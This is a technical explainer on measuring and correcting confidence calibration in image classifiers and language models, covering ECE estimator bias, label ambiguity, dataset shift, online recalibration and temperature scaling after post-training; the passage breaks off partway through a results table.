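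The noise also depends on accuracy, since $p(1-p)$ is smaller for a network that is right 95% of the time than for one right 70% of the time. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for many BiT networks after temperature scaling and found a nearly straight line that sloped up or down depending on the number of bins. Adding bins increases the noise in ECE more for the less accurate networks, which makes the accurate ones look better calibrated by comparison.

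### Averaging inside a bin hides errors

Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of predictions at two confidence levels:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy − confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| 0.92 | 0.97 | +0.05 |
| **Bin average: 0.90** | **0.90** | **0** |

The bin contributes nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 5 points. More data wouldn't reveal these errors unless the engineer also used narrower bins.

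Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned error is never larger than the true error. For any choice of bins, they also construct a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In that case, all forecasts are close to 0.5, and the event always happens when the forecast is in the lower part of its bin and never when it is in the upper part.

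That construction is extreme, so they also looked for hidden error in real networks. They took a VGG16, an older image network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, and recalibrated its confidence with Platt scaling on 20,000 images. They chose the bins on another 5,000 images and used the remaining 25,000 to measure the error. They defined this error as the square root of the average squared gap. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose significantly with more bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice as large. The average absolute gap, which is what ECE measures, also rose with the number of bins on ImageNet. The ECE results on CIFAR-10 were inconclusive because the error bars were too wide.

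Scaled networks can therefore look better calibrated than they are, but the size of the effect in this experiment is less certain because noise also rises with the number of bins. With 100 bins and 25,000 images, noise alone could produce a root-mean-square gap of up to 0.03 in this network. Kumar and colleagues don't mention subtracting this noise in their account of the experiment, and their bootstrap intervals measure how much the estimate varies, not its bias.

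### Better estimators

A *debiased estimator* subtracts the expected noise from the squared gap in each bin:

$$(\mathrm{acc}-\mathrm{conf})^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}(1-\mathrm{acc})}{n_m-1}.$$

In a bin of 667 predictions with an average confidence of 0.80 and an observed accuracy of 0.815, the squared gap is 0.000225 and the correction is 0.000226, so subtracting the correction leaves almost nothing. Meteorologists introduced this estimator. Kumar and colleagues prove that for a classifier with $B$ possible outputs, the number of test examples the estimator needs grows roughly with $\sqrt B$ instead of $B$. Going from 25 outputs to 100 then requires about twice as many examples instead of four times as many.

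Debiasing doesn't reveal errors that cancel inside a bin. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the classifier. They fit a smooth correction, then replace its outputs in each bin with their average. The classifier then has only $B$ possible confidences, so its error can be measured, but its forecasts are slightly less informative. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 held-out images and 100 bins per class, this method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

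Roelofs and colleagues' "sweep" method chooses the number of bins from the data. It uses bins of equal size and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In simulations based on ten real networks, its average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated networks.

*Kernel estimators* replace bins with a weighted average, estimating accuracy at each confidence from nearby predictions and giving closer ones more weight. The user still has to choose how far "nearby" extends. Roelofs and colleagues found that one such estimator had the least bias for perfectly calibrated networks but by far the most for realistic ones. *Smooth ECE*, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2024, sets that distance automatically. Like the smooth calibration error in the earlier theory, it can be small when neighbouring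 errors cancel.

A *hypothesis test* checks only whether the measured error is larger than noise would explain. The engineer can simulate outcomes as if the network's confidences were correct, compute the ECE each time, and compare the real ECE with these values. In the example with 10,000 images, an ECE above about 1.6% would be significant at the 5% level. But passing the test is weak evidence of calibration. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

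### Measuring calibration by how much recalibration helps

The calibration loss of a proper score can be estimated without bins. The engineer fits a recalibrator on four fifths of the test set, measures how much it lowers the log loss on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. No recalibrator can lower the expected loss by more than the calibration loss, so the measured reduction is, on average, a lower bound on the calibration loss.

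Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, extend this to the average absolute gap. Applied to confidence, their estimate is the average over held-out examples of

$$s(c)\,(\text{correct}-c),$$

where $s(c)$ is +1 if the recalibrator raises the confidence $c$ and −1 if it lowers it. At each confidence, the expected value is the true gap if the recalibrator has the direction right and minus that gap if it has it wrong. The average therefore can't exceed the true error, except through sampling noise. For groups A and B, whose gaps were +15 and −5 points, a recalibrator with both directions right gives the true error of 10%. One that raises the confidence in both groups gives 5%.

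Berta and colleagues tested this on realistic forecasts with a known error. They took predictions for tabular data sets, used a separate model to learn how often each forecast came true, and drew new labels from the learned frequencies. With two classes and error measured as the average absolute gap, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%. Standard V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error, but only 37% when error was measured as the average squared gap.

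With two classes, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-sized bins did about as well as standard V-ECE on the absolute gap. The new estimator's advantage was much clearer with more classes, where binning whole probability vectors is impractical. These results depend on the frequencies that the separate model learned, and many of the two-class classifiers were already well calibrated.

A lower bound can't show that a classifier's calibration error is small. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives an upper bound on the error for two classes, assuming that accuracy as a function of the forecast has bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls add up to less than a known limit. The assumption rules out the rapid alternation between 0 and 1 in Kumar and colleagues' example, but the data alone can't confirm that it holds.

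### Do the rankings of methods change?

Small differences in ECE often disappear or reverse under a different estimator. For each of ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibrators (histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling) to find which had the lowest error. The standard ECE agreed with their reference estimate on the best recalibrator for three networks, and the sweep method agreed for seven. The reference came from fitted curves that always rise with confidence, as the sweep method assumes, so the comparison somewhat favours that method. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that bias in the standard ECE may have affected published conclusions, including those of Guo and colleagues.

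Comparisons between families of networks are more stable. Minderer and colleagues found that even the Brier score and log loss gave largely the same results as ECE. But more accurate estimates of calibration error don't always rank models better. Berta and colleagues found that V-ECE ranked models best when there were more than two classes, while estimators that reuse the test data ranked them better on the absolute gap when there were two.

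### Which label counts as correct?

All these estimators take the labels as given, but each example usually has a single label, which hides disagreement between annotators. If 70% of annotators see a cat and 30% a dog, the majority label is "cat". A confidence of 100% in "cat" matches that label, but it is 30 percentage points too high as a forecast of what a randomly chosen annotator would answer.

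Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, constructed a simple case with three clusters of points. Annotators agree on two of the clusters and split 70 to 30 on the third. A small network trained on majority labels needed a temperature of 0.62, which raised its confidences:

| Labels used for the test | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
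| Majority | 3.25% | 1.11% |
| Random annotator | 6.26% | 9.64% |

Platt scaling and histogram binning gave nearly the same result, because they too fitted the majority labels.

The effect also appears with real annotators. For one network on CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 answers per image, Tao and colleagues fitted a temperature of 2.03 to the majority labels and 3.18 to the annotators' answers. ECE against a random annotator was 4.3% with the first temperature and 1.5% with the second. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, the corresponding errors for one language model were 10.6% and 3.2%. Their two medical data sets are weaker evidence because the annotators are simulated and their disagreement depends only on the diagnosis, not on the individual image.

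Tao and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating to annotators can worsen calibration to the majority label. They suggest applying ordinary temperature scaling afterwards if an application needs majority-label calibration. But if the first correction was also a single temperature, the second undoes it, because dividing the logits by 3.18 and then by 0.64 is the same as dividing them by 2.03.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* compared temperatures fitted to ordinary labels with temperatures fitted to people's answers in nine configurations, and measured the Brier score against those answers. The second temperature was always better, by 0.002 to 0.134. The smallest differences were those on CIFAR-10H. The larger ones came from three language models on two parts of ChaosNLI, named after the data sets SNLI and MNLI:

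| Model and data | Brier gap | ECE, ordinary labels | ECE, people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SNLI part | 0.045 | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| BERT-base, SNLI part | 0.050 | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| BERT-large, SNLI part | 0.053 | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| DistilBERT, MNLI part | 0.134 | 24.1% | 4.1% |
| BERT-base, MNLI part | 0.119 | 20.4% | 5.4% |
| BERT-large, MNLI part | 0.074 | 14.9% | 5.4% |

The last two columns show the ECE against majority labels after fitting the temperature to each kind of label. In five of the six rows, fitting to people's answers also improved calibration to the majority, sometimes by a lot, so the kind of label can't be the only cause of the gaps. The two temperatures were also fitted on different examples, with log loss for the ordinary labels and the Brier score for people's answers. The ChaosNLI examples are unusually ambiguous, and on the MNLI part, which has three possible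 answers, the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time. The comparison by Tao and colleagues isolates the effect of the label type better, because they fitted both temperatures on the same examples with log loss.

Neither study contradicts the usual definition of confidence calibration, which doesn't specify whose answer the label $Y$ records. If $Y$ is the majority label, a network can meet this definition and still be badly calibrated to individual annotators, as in the three-cluster example. A Brier gap measures a difference in calibration loss for the whole probability vector, with $Y$ drawn from people's answers, so it doesn't translate into percentage points of confidence error.

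An engineer can calibrate confidences to annotators' answers without dozens of annotators per image. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen answer per held-out example worked about as well as the full distribution of answers, with an ECE of 1.5% on CIFAR-10H in both cases.

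## Does the calibration survive a change in the data?

Suppose a recalibrated network has 0.8 confidence in its answers for both sharp and blurred photographs, and is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 70% of the blurred ones. If the two kinds are equally common, 80% of its answers are right, so it is calibrated. If users later send only blurred photographs, it is 10 percentage points overconfident, even though the network and its temperature haven't changed.

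A proper score can't prevent this, because its guarantee covers only the average score over the distribution that the held-out data come from. The best single confidence for these photographs on that distribution is 0.8, even though 0.7 would be best for the blurred ones alone. Recalibrating on more data from the same distribution would still give 0.8.

### Which changes break calibration

In the example, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of a right answer on each kind of photograph doesn't. The usual name for this kind of distribution shift is *covariate shift*. A network that gave sharp photographs 0.9 and blurred ones 0.7 would stay calibrated under any mix. For the network that gives both 0.8, the engineer can correct the fit by *importance weighting*, which multiplies the loss on each held-out input by $w(x)$, the ratio of its density in the new data to its density in the old:

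$$E_{\text{new}}[\text{loss}]=E_{\text{old}}[w(X)\cdot\text{loss}].$$

If 80% of the new photographs are blurred, the blurred ones get a weight of $0.8/0.5=1.6$ and the sharp ones $0.2/0.5=0.4$. The weighted accuracy is then 74%, which is the network's accuracy on the new mix. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the two conditions for this to work. The label probabilities for each input must stay the same, and the old data must cover every kind of input in the new data, so no weighting can help if the held-out set contains no blurred photographs.

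Under *label shift*, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. If a disease goes from affecting 10% of patients to 50%, the odds of disease rise ninefold for every patient, and a forecast of 50% should become 90%. Correcting for this takes an intercept, not just a temperature, as it did in the earlier example with unequally common classes.

Blur or noise can also make the logits worse at separating the classes. In the earlier two-class case, the logits follow normal distributions with means 2 and −2 and variance 8, so $T=2$ is exactly right. If blur halves the means and leaves the variance unchanged, the right temperature becomes 4. With $T$ still at 2, average confidence falls only from 76% to 73%, while accuracy falls from 76% to 64%.

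### Corrupted images and scrambled advertisements

Ovadia and colleagues measured how large such errors are in practice. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), images (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and newsgroup articles, and to predict clicks from 37 million records of online advertisements from the company Criteo. They fitted temperatures on unchanged data and tested on changed data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets at five intensities, making 80 changed versions of each. In the advertising data, they replaced entries in the categorical columns with random ones to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

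They compared temperature scaling with the unscaled network and with several methods that average many forecasts. An *ensemble* averages the forecasts of separately trained networks, here ten. *Dropout* averages one network's forecasts over many runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. *Variational inference* learns a distribution over the network's weights and averages the forecasts made with weights drawn from it.

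This is the ECE at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the changed versions:

| Data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unscaled | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Unscaled | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
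| ImageNet | Ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Criteo | Unscaled | 4.1% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| Criteo | Temperature scaling | 5.5% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Criteo | Ensemble | 4.4% | 10.0% | 14.1% |

The quartiles match the intensity of the corruption only roughly, because some kinds of corruption do more damage than others at the same intensity. On both image sets, the temperature-scaled network did better than the unscaled one at every quartile. But the scaled network's ECE rose sharply as the corruption intensified, and it was 18% or more on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions. The ensembles did better than the scaled network except at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, where the scaled network did slightly better.

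On the advertising data, temperature scaling raised the ECE at every quartile. It also raised the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391 and the median log loss from 0.788 to 0.829 nats. This may be because the fitted temperature was below 1. Ovadia and colleagues trained these networks for a single pass through the data, which allows little of the overfitting that usually makes networks overconfident. Ensembles had the best median Brier score (0.366), but their ECE was no better than the unscaled network's. Dropout had the lowest median ECE (8.5%).

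Size alone doesn't explain why ensembles do better on images. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, and neither its accuracy nor its calibration improved under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of only five networks kept most of the advantage. A likely reason is that the predictions of separately trained networks differ more on unfamiliar images. If all ten networks predict "cat" with 95% confidence, their average is 95%. If six predict "cat" and four predict "dog", each giving the other animal 5%, the average for "cat" is 59%. Temperature scaling a single network that predicts "cat" with 95% confidence for both images would give both the same confidence, because its logits are the same for both.

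For the newsgroup articles, the networks were trained on ten of the 20 topics and then tested on articles about the other ten. No answer can be right on such articles, so any confidence is too high. Temperature scaling barely reduced the forecasts' certainty on them. Only the ensemble's forecasts were consistently less certain on the new topics than on the old ones.

### Comparing networks instead of methods

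Minderer and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted ImageNet images, and on three sets of natural images:

- ImageNetV2 has new photographs, collected by closely following the original procedure.
- ImageNet-R has drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-A has photographs chosen because they are hard for a ResNet-50.

They fitted every temperature on unchanged ImageNet images. ECE generally rose with the severity of the corruption, as Ovadia and colleagues had also found. It rose more slowly for Vision Transformers and for MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, than for other families, both before and after temperature scaling. Larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on unchanged images, but in most families they were better calibrated under strong corruption, especially after temperature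 scaling.

The two papers' findings seem to conflict on whether calibration carries over to changed data. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on unchanged data doesn't usually mean better calibration on changed data. Minderer and colleagues found that the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on the changed datasets.

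These findings are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues mainly compared methods on similar networks, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks using the same method. Fitting a temperature can bring almost any network's average confidence close to its accuracy on unchanged images, but it doesn't change how fast accuracy falls as the images become blurred, so a low ECE obtained this way predicts little about calibration on blurred images. A network that loses less accuracy to blur has less room to become overconfident. This is consistent with the strong correlation Minderer and colleagues found between accuracy and calibration on the changed sets.

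They write that one can "reasonably hope" for the same on unanticipated changes in the data, and I wouldn't claim more than that. ImageNet-A also puts ResNet-based families such as BiT at a disadvantage, since it was built from photographs that another ResNet misclassified.

### When scaling makes a shifted network worse

In Hekler and colleagues' study, ECE without scaling often fell for the newer, underconfident networks when the data changed. On ImageNetV2, ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on ImageNet for the three newest networks and 1.6 to 5.1 points higher for the three older ones. Corrupting images usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets underconfidence.

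Temperature scaling removes the safety margin that an underconfident network has. Suppose a network is right on 86% of unchanged images with an average confidence of 77%. If blur lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 69%, it is almost calibrated on the blurred images. But if scaling first raises its confidence on unchanged images to 86%, its confidence on blurred images might be 79%, which is 9 points too high. Hekler and colleagues measured this effect for EVA, one of the newest networks. At the two highest severities of corruption, scaling left its ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points higher than without scaling. Isotonic regression and splines also worsened EVA's calibration at these severities.

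Scaling had mixed results under natural changes in the data. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on the harder ImageNet-A, and it worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNetV2. The older ResNet and ViT improved on both datasets. After scaling, the newer networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe changes, which agrees with Minderer and colleagues. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images of skin lesions, ECE again rose with corruption, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They therefore attribute the robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on large amounts of similar data rather than to the architecture.

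The direction of the original error explains much of this pattern. If a network is overconfident on unchanged data, its fitted temperature is above 1. Shift usually requires an even higher temperature, so the old one corrects only part of the overconfidence. A fitted temperature close to 1 has little effect, and one below 1 raises confidence that the shift may already have made too high.

Two papers measure how much calibration error can remain when the data change. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) trains networks on broad classes and tests them on subtypes that were missing from the training data, as if a network had to recognise dogs of unfamiliar breeds. For a ResNet-50 on four data sets, ECE after scaling with the same temperature was 1.4% to 2.2% on the familiar subtypes and 8.3% to 19.6% on the new ones, even though the task and the list of classes had not changed. *Beyond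 Accuracy* (2026) tests large networks, some pretrained on satellite data and others on general images, on satellite images with added cloud.

| Networks | Change in the data | ECE without scaling | ECE with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on IN-25 | New subtypes | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50 on iNat-25 | New subtypes | 19.3% | 8.3% |
| Pretrained on satellite data (average) | Cloud, severity 3 | 40.0% | 40.3% |
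| Pretrained on general images (average) | Cloud, severity 3 | 24.1% | 25.1% |

Scaling did improve calibration on the cloudless images. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, a temperature fitted on clean data "cannot correct for shift it was never exposed to". The subtype results, however, show that it sometimes corrects for much of the shift, but the engineer can't tell from the clean data how much.

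### Fitting on more than one kind of data

The simplest remedy is to label some of the new data and fit the temperature again. This takes few labels because only one number is being fitted. For groups A and B, the standard error of $T$ was about 0.07 with 1,000 examples, so it would be about 0.14 with 250. That is precise enough to detect a change like the one from 2 to 4 in the blur example. The new temperature, like the old one, is only right for the data it was fitted on.

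If the data come from several known sources, calibrating on the pooled data isn't enough to ensure calibration on each source. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) treated each kind and severity of corruption in ImageNet-C as a separate *domain*, which made 76 domains, counting the unchanged images as one. A single temperature fitted to all of them gave real networks good calibration on the pooled data but much worse calibration on individual domains, as in the example of the two hospitals.

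Their method lets the temperature depend on the input:

1. Fit a separate temperature $T_k$ on labelled data from each domain $k$.
2. Take the features that the network computes just before its last layer, and fit a linear regression that predicts $T_k$ from them.
3. For a new input, predict a temperature from its features and divide the logits by it.

The user doesn't have to say which domain a new input comes from. These are the average ECEs per domain for a ResNet-50:

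| Data | Known domains, one temperature | Known domains, predicted temperatures | New domains, one temperature | New domains, predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 5.80% | 3.84% | 5.70% | 4.55% |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 9.83% | 2.85% | 13.78% | 5.25% |
| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 11.61% | 9.90% | 10.75% | 9.76% |

Predicted temperatures gave the lower ECE on both known and new domains in all ten combinations of network and data that Yu and colleagues tested. The gain was smallest for a Vision Transformer on new ImageNet-C domains, where ECE fell from 4.01% to 3.86%. The results on the landmark data are hard to interpret because some domains have little more than 300 images. With 15 bins and an accuracy near 80%, even a perfectly calibrated network could have an average ECE of about 7% on 300 images.

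The method needs labelled data from several domains, and new domains have to resemble them. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, consider this highly impractical. They likewise object that an earlier proposal, which fits the recalibrator on randomly distorted copies of the held-out images, works only to the extent that the distortions resemble the real change.

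Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural changes in the data, such as new scanners for mammograms and new staining procedures for tissue samples. The best approach for single networks was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out images before fitting the recalibrator, at a ratio of about one to ten. When the data changed, temperature scaling with these textures did at least as well as a recent method designed for such changes, which also uses the textures.

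No class is right for a photograph of a texture, so the textures presumably push the fitted temperature up. A higher temperature lowers the network's confidence on every input, including familiar ones. On five of the eight data sets, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on unchanged data. We should expect this from a proper score, because the fitted temperature is now the best one for a mixture that includes textures, not for the original data alone. The best number of textures also varied between data sets, and an engineer can't tune it without examples of the shifted data.

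Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged ensembles of three networks, which again improved calibration both with and without shift. Scaling each network before averaging gave lower error on changed data than scaling the average, which often did better on unchanged data. The earlier example of two calibrated forecasters suggests why, since their average was underconfident and underconfidence can offset the overconfidence that shift adds. Also adding textures often made the ensembles worse. The best results overall came from ensembles of networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each network before averaging.

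### Recalibrating as labels arrive

If the correct label becomes known soon after each forecast, as it does for weather or advertising clicks, recalibration can continue during use, without assuming that the data stay the same. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) cites a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes are.

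The original guarantee relies on random forecasts and assumes that the outcome can't depend on the forecaster's latest random draw. An opponent who saw each forecast in advance could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 points. Foster and Hart prove that forecasts calibrated in the usual squared-error sense also have a calibration loss that goes to zero under every bounded proper score. Their result doesn't cover log loss, which is unbounded.

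Uninformative forecasts can easily be calibrated, so a useful method must also preserve the quality of the original forecasts. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, give a method for yes-or-no events that does both. In each round, the method receives the network's forecast, issues its own, and then sees the outcome. After about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds, up to a constant factor, its expected calibration error is at most $\varepsilon$ and its expected squared loss is at most $\varepsilon^2$ above the network's. They also prove that no method can meet both bounds in substantially fewer rounds. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about a thousand times as many labels.

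One experiment tested the method on a network that distinguishes cats from dogs with 89.6% accuracy. It replayed 2,000 test images 100 times and flipped each label with a probability of 20% in the second half of the stream. The images and the network's forecasts stayed the same, so importance weighting would have had nothing to correct. Recalibration reduced the calibration error over the whole stream from 15.4% to 1.2%.

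Recalibration also reduced accuracy from roughly 82% to 78.6%. The first figure is an estimate based on the network's original accuracy and the flipped labels. Hu and colleagues avoided this loss by first correcting each forecast using past outcomes for similar forecasts. The combination had an accuracy of 82.4% and a calibration error of 1.3%. Their theory doesn't cover classifiers with more than two classes, because correcting the confidence can change which class has the highest probability.

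The guarantee also applies only to the stream as a whole. If forecasts of 80% come true 90% of the time before a change and 70% after it, over equally long periods, they count as perfectly calibrated. To check whether the confidences are calibrated now, an engineer has to measure them using only recent labels.

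## Does the same hold for language models?

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are *tokens*, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. It assigns a probability to each possible next token and writes an answer by drawing one token after another. Users want to know whether the whole answer is right, and three different numbers could serve as the confidence in it:

- **Next-token probability** is the number that the softmax produces at each step.
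- **Meaning-level probability** is the total probability of all answers with the same meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer.
- **Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes out as part of its text, such as "90% sure".

In *pretraining*, developers minimise log loss on the next token over a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Pretraining's log loss acts directly only on next-token probabilities. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, so the meaning-level probability is also a next-token probability. Stated confidence, however, is text that the model generates, so a low log loss makes it resemble what people write, which needn't match how often the model is right.

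### From tokens to meanings

The log losses of an answer's tokens add up to the log loss of the whole answer. If $p(y)$ is the probability of the reference answer word for word, and $\pi(y)$ is the total probability of all answers with its meaning, then

$$-\ln p(y)=-\ln \pi(y)-\ln\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

A language model's log loss has two parts, one for the meaning of the text and one for its wording. The total can therefore fall because the model predicts wording better, even while the probabilities it gives to meanings get worse.

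Temperature scaling can also change a language model's accuracy, because it preserves the order of the tokens but may not preserve the order of the meanings. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Paris" (30%), "It's" (30%, always followed by "Paris") or "Rome" (40%). At $T=1$, the answer Paris has a total probability of 60%. At $T=0.25$ it has 39%, because the lower temperature favours the most likely opening, and the predicted answer changes to Rome. Mattei and Loureiro also challenge the common claim that a higher temperature always makes a language model's text more diverse.

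### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues take the most probable meaning as the model's prediction and that meaning's probability as its confidence. Suppose a base model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the preferred answer by $w\approx0.64$, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1, would lower the confidence to 60% and reduce the log loss by about 0.023 nats per answer. By a version of the earlier local-optimality theorem, the model is confidence calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind lowers the expected loss.

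The model would have to make this correction token by token. Let $g(z)$ be the probability that an answer beginning with the text $z$ ends up with the preferred meaning. Adding up the corrected probabilities of all continuations shows that the probability of the next token $a$ must be multiplied by

$$\frac{1+(w-1)\,g(za)}{1+(w-1)\,g(z)}.$$

Before the first token, $g$ is 0.7. Opening with "Paris" or "Rome" settles the answer, so the correction multiplies the probability of "Paris" by 0.86 and that of "Rome" by 1.33. Opening with "The" leaves $g$ at 0.7, so its probability stays the same and the correction comes later in the sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network can make all these changes if the network can already compute $g$ at every point. Computing $g$ requires predicting which answer the model will give, but not whether that answer is right.

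The argument assumes that training finds such corrections and that the loss is locally optimal on each set of questions separately, not just on average over the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect the second assumption to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

They tested the argument in over 650 experiments, on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question they drew 50 answers at $T=1$, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. Nearly all base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a full sentence. The calibration error didn't depend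 on accuracy.

The measurement could miss small errors. With 50 samples, the standard error of a measured confidence is up to 7 percentage points. The experiments also used smooth ECE, in which errors at nearby confidence levels can cancel.

In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. They used Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, with three answer styles, on school mathematics. Models whose answers the add-on predicted more accurately were also better calibrated. This supports the argument, although a correlation across 15 related cases can't establish the cause.

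One explanation for the contrast with older image classifiers is that training stops at different points. Developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue training to improve accuracy.

### What reinforcement learning and written reasoning change

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not encourage a model to keep its probabilities calibrated. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time gets an average reward of $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, while one that always gives the first answer gets 0.60. The best policy therefore has a meaning-level confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

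Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The clearest evidence comes from three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned with log loss on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which had also been trained with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and its loss is not proper. That may explain the worse calibration, but the change in training data may also have contributed.

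*Chain-of-thought* prompts, which make a model write out its reasoning before the answer, also upset calibration on mathematics. The argument gives a reason to expect that they might, because the model often can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning. Base models became underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the samples, used as its confidence, was often much lower than its accuracy. If the right answer makes up 60% of the samples on every question, the most common answer has 60% confidence and 100% accuracy. For a single sampled answer, 60% would be the correct confidence, because it is right 60% of the time.

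### A weaker condition from the slope of the loss

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a condition that needs far less from training. Let $A$ be the set of responses to which the model gives more than a threshold probability, which is one divided by the number of plausible wrong responses. For a birthday with 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364. The model's total probability for $A$ is $\hat p(A)$, and the share of the training distribution in $A$ is $p(A)$. Multiplying the probability of every response in $A$ by $s$, and rescaling, changes the expected log loss by

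$$\ln\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr)-p(A)\ln s.$$

At $s=1$ the slope of this expression is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. Kalai and colleagues call its absolute value $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss. For example, when $\hat p(A)$ is 0.9 and $p(A)$ is 0.8, rescaling with $s\approx0.44$ lowers the loss by 0.044 nats. Training that reaches a local minimum should therefore make $\delta$ small if the model family can approximate this rescaling.

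Adjusting one number gives one equation, as with a fitted temperature. In a multiple-choice test with four options and one right answer, the threshold is 1/3. If only the preferred option ever exceeds it, $\delta$ is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. A $\delta$ of zero is then only mean calibration, and there can still be large errors at each confidence level. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a uniform distribution over all responses has $\delta=0$.

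The condition also compares the model with its training text rather than with the truth. Suppose the training text gives the right date for 30% of questions about obscure birthdays and "I don't know" for the rest. A model that always writes "I don't know" never gives a false date, but its $\delta$ is 0.3. Kalai and colleagues use $\delta$ to argue that base models must make some errors, because a model that makes none on facts without a learnable pattern must have a large $\delta$. Their argument doesn't rule out a model that is both error-free and confidence calibrated, such as one that looks up the answers it has and otherwise writes "I don't know".

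### Refitting a temperature after post-training

If post-training mainly makes the probabilities too extreme, a temperature should repair much of the damage. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, tested this on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They measured ECE with ten bins, and these are seven of their 12 post-trained models:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after |
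|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.1% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1% | 2.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.6% | 3.4% |

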